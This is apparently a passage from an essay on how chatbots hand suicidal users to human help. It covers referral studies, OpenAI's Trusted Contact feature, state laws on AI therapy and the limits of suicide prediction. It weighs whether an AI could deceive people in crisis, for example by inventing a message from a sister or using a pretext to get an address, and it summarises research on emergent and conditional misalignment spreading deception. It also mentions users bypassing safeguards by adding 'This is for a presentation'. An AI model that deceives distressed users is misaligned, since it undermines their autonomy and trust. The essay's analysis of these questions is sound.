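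Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the replies that missed an action. In 94.5% of those conversations, the model still offered some route to human help, and in 77.0% it named a crisis line or an emergency service. If every reply that met all the criteria also offered a route, models that had recognized the crisis offered none in only about 2% of conversations (0.353 × 0.055). By contrast, Nepal and colleagues counted any pointer to another person as a referral, even a passing remark that 988 is always there.

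The studies also differed in which replies they looked at. Rein and colleagues graded only the last reply in each conversation. In 21% of the incomplete longer conversations, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. This is close to what Nepal and colleagues saw after a refusal.

The users also differed. Those in the Nepal study began with plain statements such as "I have thought about killing myself", while some in DistressBench only hinted at their distress. Models tend to do better with plain statements. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports the same pattern in 300 role plays that clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. In DistressBench, one older model, Llama 4 Maverick, met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognizing a crisis, and a model that doesn't recognize a crisis is unlikely to refer the user to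 a human responder.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the broadest of these tests in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model variants released since May 2024, and scored the models on 14 kinds of behaviour. Newer models connected users to human support significantly more often than older ones such as GPT-4o, and almost never endorsed suicide.

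| | Nepal and colleagues | Rein and colleagues | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Discloses plainly, then refuses help on a script | Clinician-written; sometimes indirect | Simulated by AI; many difficult cases |
| What the researchers scored | Any referral, reply by reply | Specific actions in the last reply | 14 behaviours across a conversation |
| Main finding on handoff | Nearly universal at first, then often dropped | Often incomplete, seldom absent | More common in newer models |

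Transluce found that newer models are better at this, while Nepal and colleagues found that newer versions give up sooner. Both can be true, because Transluce compared models released over two years, whereas Nepal and colleagues compared each model with the version just before it, and only on what it did after a refusal. A company can easily improve a model's first reply while its fifth gets worse.

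A reply can also combine a referral with harmful help. According to Axios' *Study*, Transluce found that a model may tell a user to seek support and still help with a farewell note in the same reply. A safety filter can cause a different failure by blocking the whole reply, including any phone number the user could call. One model in DistressBench returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, and this was far more likely when a user was growing agitated than when a user was planning suicide.

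Companies could probably fix much of this. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own reply beside one that met a criterion they had missed, and asked which was better to send. For 85.0% of the missed criteria, by weight, the model did not prefer the reply that met the criterion but could identify it once told the criterion. In many cases the models gave reasons for leaving the help out. Leaving it out may sometimes be right, since longer replies scored higher in this test but a person in crisis may not read them. Still, the results suggest that the models can usually do what the clinicians wanted.

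### Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI began to offer a handoff that does not depend on the user picking up a phone in the middle of a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation and must accept it within a week.
3. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation.
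4. Trained staff review the case, ideally in under an hour.
5. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in. It contains no quotations from the chat.

Advance consent works better here than it would for a lie, because a friend's visit is just as real if the woman arranged it in March. OpenAI is also more open than some crisis centres, because it warns the user before it alerts anyone. But users can remove their contact at any time, so the warning apparently gives a woman who wants to be left alone a chance to remove hers while the reviewers are still reading.

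The arrangement helps only people who know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer who had never used ChatGPT opened an account to see whether the app would mention Trusted Contact, but it didn't. When she asked, ChatGPT said she might be thinking of another app, and it did not confirm that the feature existed until a reporter insisted. She was using the voice version, where the feature was not yet available. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no numbers.

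Clinicians who spoke to NPR liked the idea but had reservations about how it would work. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, thought OpenAI should ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found it simple to set up but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. People in her support groups, many of whom have lived through suicidal crises, had asked for something like it. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so those who have never told anybody may be reluctant to name a contact. She also doubted that software could replace a clinician in helping a patient choose the right person.

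The choice of contact matters. The woman's sister has not spoken to her for a year and might ignore the message or answer it badly. A friend who would come at once may be asleep at two in the morning with the phone on silent.

Alerts can also fail to go out. ChatGPT already had a similar system for parents of teenagers, and Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested it in October 2026. OpenAI disputes the result, which was reported in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It is unclear from the total how many prompts should have led to an alert, but two is very few for a safety test.

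### What California requires

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, has made referral a legal duty since January 2026. It applies to AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not to bots that only do customer service. Companies must have and publish a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many of these referrals they have made.

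The law sets a useful minimum, but it regulates the initial referral, which chatbots already handle well. All 17 chatbots in the Nepal study referred users when they first disclosed suicidal thoughts. Nepal and colleagues note that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do when the user refuses. Counting referrals would not show how well a chatbot follows up, because one that gives a number and drops the subject counts the same as one that helps the person use it. A better report might include how many users went on to contact a service, though a company could find that out only with their permission or by offering the connection itself.

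### Asking why the user refuses

Gatekeeper training prepares ordinary people, such as teachers or hairdressers, for the moment when someone refuses help. The best-known course is Question, Persuade, Refer. Its three steps are to raise the subject of suicide openly, talk the person into getting help, and then put them in touch with someone who can give it, if possible by going along. Persuading mostly means finding out what keeps the person from accepting help and doing something about it.

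The evidence for the training is mixed. In a 2008 trial, Peter Wyman and colleagues randomly assigned staff at 32 American secondary schools to take the course early or later. A year on, trained staff knew more and felt more confident. But the increase in asking students about suicide was mainly among staff who already talked with students about distress. A chatbot might ask more readily, since it doesn't get embarrassed.

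Suppose the woman has just written that she isn't going to ring anyone. A short honest reply might be:

> "You don't have to call. What puts you off? If it's talking out loud, you can text 988 instead, and I can help you write the first message. If you're worried about what they might do, I can tell you, including the parts you may not like. I'm a computer program, so I can't come over or see whether you're safe, and tonight you need someone who can. Have you done anything to hurt yourself today?"

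The reply accepts that she won't ring but doesn't agree that she should be alone. It asks what is stopping her from ringing, suggests a smaller next step, and says clearly what a chatbot can't do. In the Nepal study, no chatbot combined persistence, attention to safety, openness about its limits and questions about barriers.

The chatbot's next step depends on her answer. If she feels she would be wasting the counsellor's time, the chatbot can tell her that counsellors take these calls because they want to talk to people in her position. If a call went badly last year, the chatbot can ask what happened and look for a different service or a person she trusts.

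The hardest answer to respond to is that she is afraid of the police. The chatbot can say that 988 seldom sends anyone without the caller's consent. But counsellors send someone without consent much more often when a caller is at imminent risk, and she has a plan for tonight. An honest chatbot has to tell her that someone may come if she and the counsellor can't agree on a way to keep her safe. It can add that reaching an agreement is the best way to prevent this, and that some peer support lines never send anyone without consent. She may still refuse. Nobody has tested whether replies like these lead more people to accept help than repeating the number does.

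### People whom a handoff does not reach

Most people don't act on a referral. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide called it. Many patients who leave an emergency department after a suicidal crisis never attend follow-up care. A review of programmes that encourage people to seek help found that they improved attitudes but not, on average, behaviour. People with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, a pattern researchers call help negation. A referral in 99.7% of first replies may therefore lead to very few calls.

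Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American policy analyst, confided for months in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her human therapist, parents and best friend did not know that she was suicidal. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

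That may be true, but it is hard to establish from one person's life. Some people confide in a chatbot because they have already decided not to tell a person. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that many people feel they would burden others, and that a free, nonjudgmental chatbot that is always available has an obvious appeal. They may close the app and tell nobody if it answers every message with a phone number, but it may also become a reason not to look for human support if it stops mentioning people altogether. It is probably better for the chatbot to keep talking with her, work on a safety plan, and return to the idea of involving another person whenever something she says gives an opening.

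Some countries have no national crisis line, and some lines close at night or don't take text messages. We can learn little about such places from these tests, because Rein and colleagues used American crisis services as their standard, and Nepal and colleagues ran every conversation in English from Virginia. A chatbot that guesses the wrong country may give a user in London a number that works only in the United States. Where no service exists, the best handoff may be to a neighbour, a relative or a local doctor.

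### Tricking someone into a handoff

If honest offers fail so often, a defender of exceptions can propose a more modest lie than the invented email from the woman's sister. The chatbot could tell her that it is passing her to a more advanced version of itself, then connect her to a human counsellor instead. This lie is easier to defend because it gives her no false reason to live, lasts a minute or two, and ends with real help.

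If a chatbot hands a user to a counsellor without telling her, the counsellor has to either keep pretending to be a machine or tell her at once that the chatbot tricked her. Crisis counsellors work by building an alliance with the user, and deception is a bad way to start. She can also leave with a single tap. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest offer would bring 30 of every 100 such users to a counsellor and that 90% of them would stay, which makes 27. If the trick brought 45, more than 60% of them would have to stay after learning the truth for the trick to do better. Those who left would have lost trust in both the counsellor and the chatbot. Falsely promising that 988 never sends the police has the same weakness, and it would be worse if officers then arrived.

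A lie that gets her address is harder to reject. Suppose she has said she is about to act, honest requests for her address have failed, and nobody knows where she is. The chatbot could ask for her address on the pretext of looking up a nearby service, then give it to an ambulance crew. The lie would still work if she left the conversation or soon stopped believing it. It would enable a rescue that many societies already allow, and she could see and contest what the crew did once they arrived. Considered as a single act, it may be the most defensible lie anyone could tell her, and if it saved her life, it would be hard to say the chatbot should have kept to the truth.

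The lie would mostly harm other users. A chatbot needs to know roughly where people are to give them a number that works, and people who had heard about the lie would have a reason not to say. A company could make the lie unnecessary in many cases by asking people when they sign up whether it may share their location with emergency services if their life is in danger. Those who agreed would know in advance that this could happen, as users of Trusted Contact do, and the chatbot could remind them before anyone came.

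## Whether clinicians' exceptions suit AI used by millions

A doctor who withholds a frightening test result has examined the patient, answers to a regulator, and will probably see the patient again. Most of the exceptions that still let clinicians conceal information depend on conditions like these. A general chatbot meets few of them, even if a company could argue that it does some of a clinician's work and should have the same latitude.

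| Condition | Clinician | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the person | Examination, history, often relatives' accounts | What the user types, perhaps with some memory of earlier chats |
| Verified facts | Can check records or phone a relative | Usually can't tell a true story from an invented one |
| Licence | Has one and can lose it | Has none |
| Supervision | Colleagues or a court, if there is time | Nobody, unless the company pays reviewers |
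| Record | Notes, often incomplete | A full transcript, if the company keeps it |
| Liability | Patients can complain or sue | Largely unsettled |
| Follow-up | Somebody has to tell the patient and deal with the result | Ends when the user closes the app |

The lack of verified facts is a serious problem for the invented email. A clinician who thought the sister might help could call her, and might get a real message to pass on. Follow-up is nearly as important, because the clinicians' exceptions end with somebody telling the patient the truth. A company could send the woman a correction the next day, but she might read it with nobody there to see how she took it.

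The chatbot does better than the clinician on the record, because a transcript contains every word of the pressure it has applied.

### State laws on AI therapy

Several American states have decided that an unlicensed chatbot should not act as a therapist. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Some of these laws are not complete bans. Tennessee's forbids companies to develop or deploy AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Vermont allows AI mental health services that a professional provides or that form part of approved research (Digital Health Insights, 2026).

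Illinois has one of the strictest laws, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping, but remain fully responsible for what it produces. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

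Other states allow such chatbots under certain conditions. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bars their makers from selling what users type (Moen 2026, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*). New York lets chatbots operate if they detect users who are heading towards self-harm (Lopopolo 2026). New York therefore requires companies to look for a state of mind that therapists in Illinois may not let software detect. No federal law resolves these differences between states.

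These laws mostly cover services offered as therapy. As in Europe, a company that denies offering treatment can hardly claim a therapist's permissions. If a company defended the false email as treatment, it would come close to admitting that it practises therapy without a licence.

Burying consent to benevolent lies in a chatbot's terms of service would not help much either. In Illinois, a therapist who wants to use AI on recorded sessions needs the client's specific written consent, and accepting general terms of use does not count. If a state applied the same standard to benevolent lies, the chatbot's terms would not meet it.

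The law on liability is less developed. Many states considered bills on liability for harm caused by AI tools, but none had passed in 2026 as of Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). States can still use older laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). A company that deliberately deceived suicidal adults would risk more such lawsuits.

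### How well anyone can predict suicide

An exception for people at imminent risk also requires the system to recognize them. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms flagged between 45% and 82% of the people who later harmed or killed themselves, and correctly left between 91% and 95% of everyone else unflagged. But only 6% to 17% of the people they flagged went on to harm or kill themselves.

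The predictions are so poor because suicide is rare. Suppose the people flagged have ten times their group's overall odds of suicide, which is slightly better than the algorithms' average performance. About 2% of people who leave hospital after self-harm die by suicide within a year, which is odds of 2 to 98. The odds for those flagged would be 20 to 98, so about 17% of them would die by suicide. In the general population, where the yearly rate is about 0.01%, only about one in a thousand people flagged would die by suicide within a year.

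Another review, *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, reports that an average of 41% of flags were correct across 46 articles. But it also covered suicidal thoughts, which are much more common than suicide. Spittal and colleagues point out that high figures can also be misleading because many researchers build samples in which half the people have harmed themselves, which makes a flag far more likely to be right than in ordinary life.

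These algorithms typically use sources such as health records to make predictions over months or years. A chatbot can use what someone is writing now, and a person who names a plan and a time provides much stronger evidence than a diagnosis does. The chatbot may therefore judge that person's risk more accurately than these studies suggest, though many people are vaguer about what they intend.

Clinicians are poor at predicting suicide too. Spittal and colleagues found the algorithms no better than the risk scales clinicians have used for decades, which many clinical guidelines strongly discourage. A chatbot could therefore match a human without being perfect, which is a fair point in favor of an exception. But none of the exceptions that clinicians keep depends on predicting suicide. For example, staff who hide a tablet in a resident's food have to establish that the resident can't make the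 decision, which they can assess by talking to the resident.

Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated for self-harm and offering all of them good aftercare, without first sorting them by risk. A chatbot can follow this advice with honest methods, but not with deceptive ones such as a forged email. For example, it can ask everyone who mentions suicide whether they are safe, which does little harm if most of them are.

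### The arithmetic of one week

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1.2 million people mention suicide to a chatbot in a week and that 1% of them, or 12,000, are at imminent risk. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of those at imminent risk and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | At imminent risk | Not at imminent risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,800 | 59,400 | 70,200 |
| Not flagged | 1,200 | 1,128,600 | 1,129,800 |

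If the chatbot manipulated everyone it flagged, about 85% of the people it manipulated (59,400 of 70,200) would not be at imminent risk. One might be a man who wrote about his brother's suicide in grief. This detector is better than the ones in the studies, since its flag multiplies the odds of imminent risk by 18. For even half of its flags to be right, its specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%.

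A defender of exceptions can accept all this and still argue that a death is far worse than a lie. Suppose manipulation raises the chance of survival by one percentage point over the best honest conversation. It would then save 108 of the 10,800 people at risk every week, and the chatbot would deceive 650 people for each life saved. Many people would accept that trade-off, and I suspect most parents of a suicidal child would.

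But nobody knows whether the advantage exists. If manipulation lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point, the same policy leads to 108 more deaths a week. The persuasion experiments were too imprecise to distinguish between these two cases, and none of them involved people in crisis.

### One policy in every conversation

When thousands of clinicians each use their own judgment, they make different mistakes, and colleagues may notice if one of them does unusually badly. A chatbot with a mistaken policy repeats the mistake in every conversation where the policy applies. The company may be slow to find out, because a user who stops writing may have felt better or may have died.

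The policy also affects people the chatbot never lies to. Those who know about it may doubt good news that is true, and some may stop telling the chatbot that they are suicidal so that it has no reason to lie to them.

An exception that lets AI manipulate people at imminent risk could do more harm than good if it led enough of them to stop confiding in it. Suppose an honest conversation raises the chance of survival by five percentage points compared with saying nothing, and manipulation adds another 0.9. If 15% of the 12,000 people at imminent risk each week kept quiet, 90 more would die, while manipulation would save about 92 of the rest. Above roughly that share, the exception would cause more deaths than it prevents. If an honest conversation raised survival by only one point, the break-even share would be about 47%. No study has measured how many people would keep quiet, which is one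 of the largest gaps in the case for either side.

Some users would also fake a crisis. Many would do it out of curiosity and post the chatbot's lies online, which would make the policy widely known within days. Others would do it for gain. A tenant might tell an AI agent with access to his email that he will kill himself tonight unless his landlord believes he has paid the rent. If the exception covers whatever keeps a user alive, it would allow the agent to forge a receipt. A company could prevent this by allowing the AI to lie only to the user who claims to be suicidal, since people have less reason to fake a crisis if they are the ones who will be deceived.

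Users already try to get around safeguards by making claims that a chatbot can't check. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes adding "This is for a presentation" to a dangerous request as a common way to do this. A claim to be suicidal would be harder to dismiss, because the chatbot would be right to take it seriously.

### Whether trained deception spreads

A company might have to train its model to lie well in a crisis, and training a model to misbehave in one area can change how it behaves in others. In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

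Deception seems especially prone to spread. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 sets of bad examples, such as incorrect financial advice, then tested them on other subjects and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour. Deception rose on average in all eight models and changed the most of the eight behaviours on nine of the 13 datasets. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed.

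The effect varied widely between models. Domingues and colleagues measured each increase in deception as a share of the gap between a model's original deception rate and 100%. By this measure, deception rose by 64% in Ministral-3-14B but by only 0.5% in Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model. That model may be unusually resistant, or the training method may have affected too little of it. The models also deceived in 46% to 70% of these tests before this training, so the tests were evidently good at provoking deception. The results therefore don't show how often a model would deceive in ordinary use.

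Even a small share of bad training examples may make a model less honest. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training data. When wrong answers made up 1% of the mix, one small model's honesty score fell by about 25% and another's by 8%. But on a separate test, the second model deceived slightly less often after training with 5% wrong answers than with none, so small amounts seem to have inconsistent effects.

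A company would presumably train its model to lie only to people in crisis and to be honest with everyone else. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested several versions of this idea. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was for fishing.

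Another of their experiments more closely resembles allowing an AI to lie only in certain situations. They trained GPT-4.1 with an instruction to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and everything else "truthfully and helpfully". When they tested it with the same instruction, it gave misaligned answers to about 12% of questions on other subjects, or 22% if another model had written the training answers. If training a model to lie in a crisis had a similar effect, the model might pass every ordinary safety test and be dangerous mainly in conversations with suicidal people.

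There are reasons to doubt that training an AI to make such exceptions would cause wider misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that misbehaviour is strongest on prompts close to the training data and that researchers can predict much of the pattern, so a company would know where to look. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that white lies and malicious lies have distinguishable patterns inside a model, and researchers can turn each up or down separately. Giving bad conduct a legitimate purpose during training also helps. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained to write insecure code for teaching did not become broadly misaligned, although mentioning a cybersecurity class later brought back some of the misbehaviour.

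None of these researchers trained a model to tell kind lies to people in distress. Poisoned recipes are clearly malicious, and lies meant to save a life might teach a model something quite different. A company might not need to train the model either, since many models will deceive when instructed to. The risk of spread is therefore a reason to test before training, but a weaker objection to the exception than the loss of trust.

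### Audits and clinical products

Scale can also help with oversight. A company can search every transcript of its chatbot's conversations for lies, whereas no hospital can listen to every conversation between its doctors and patients. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, the company's mental health chatbot, from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. Ash has two safeguards. The model itself can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier reads what users write and can display a banner with links to human help.

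An AI judge looked for conversations about suicide or self-injury, and psychologists reviewed those it had flagged repeatedly (or, in the first half of the sample, at least once) but the classifier had missed. They found three cases of self-injury in which the user got no crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk. The true numbers may be higher, because nobody reviewed conversations that both the judge and the classifier had missed.

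An audit like this can show whether a system followed its rules. It would be much less useful for judging whether a lie was justified, because a transcript doesn't include what happened after the conversation or what an honest reply would have achieved.

Having people review each lie before the chatbot tells it could be practical. Reviewing the 70,200 people flagged in the invented week, at ten minutes each, would take about 290 full-time reviewers, while reviewing everyone who mentions suicide would take thousands. Reviewers could remove many of the mistaken flags, but they would have to work through the night and reply within minutes.

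A licensed clinical product could meet more of the conditions. The provider would have its patients' names and medical histories, a clinician would be on call, and somebody would see the patients the following week. Patients could also agree beforehand to particular kinds of influence, such as annoying, repeated reminders. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "consented guidance", as opposed to "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets a user's goals.

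Some of the new state laws leave room to develop such a product. The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) lets professionals test AI systems in research that an ethics board oversees, as long as nobody offers the systems to consumers. Outside research, it lets AI take part in a therapeutic conversation only if the professional also takes part in real time.

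Even then, the product would be allowed to do only what its clinicians are allowed to do, and they aren't allowed to invent a message from a patient's sister when the patient can decide for herself.
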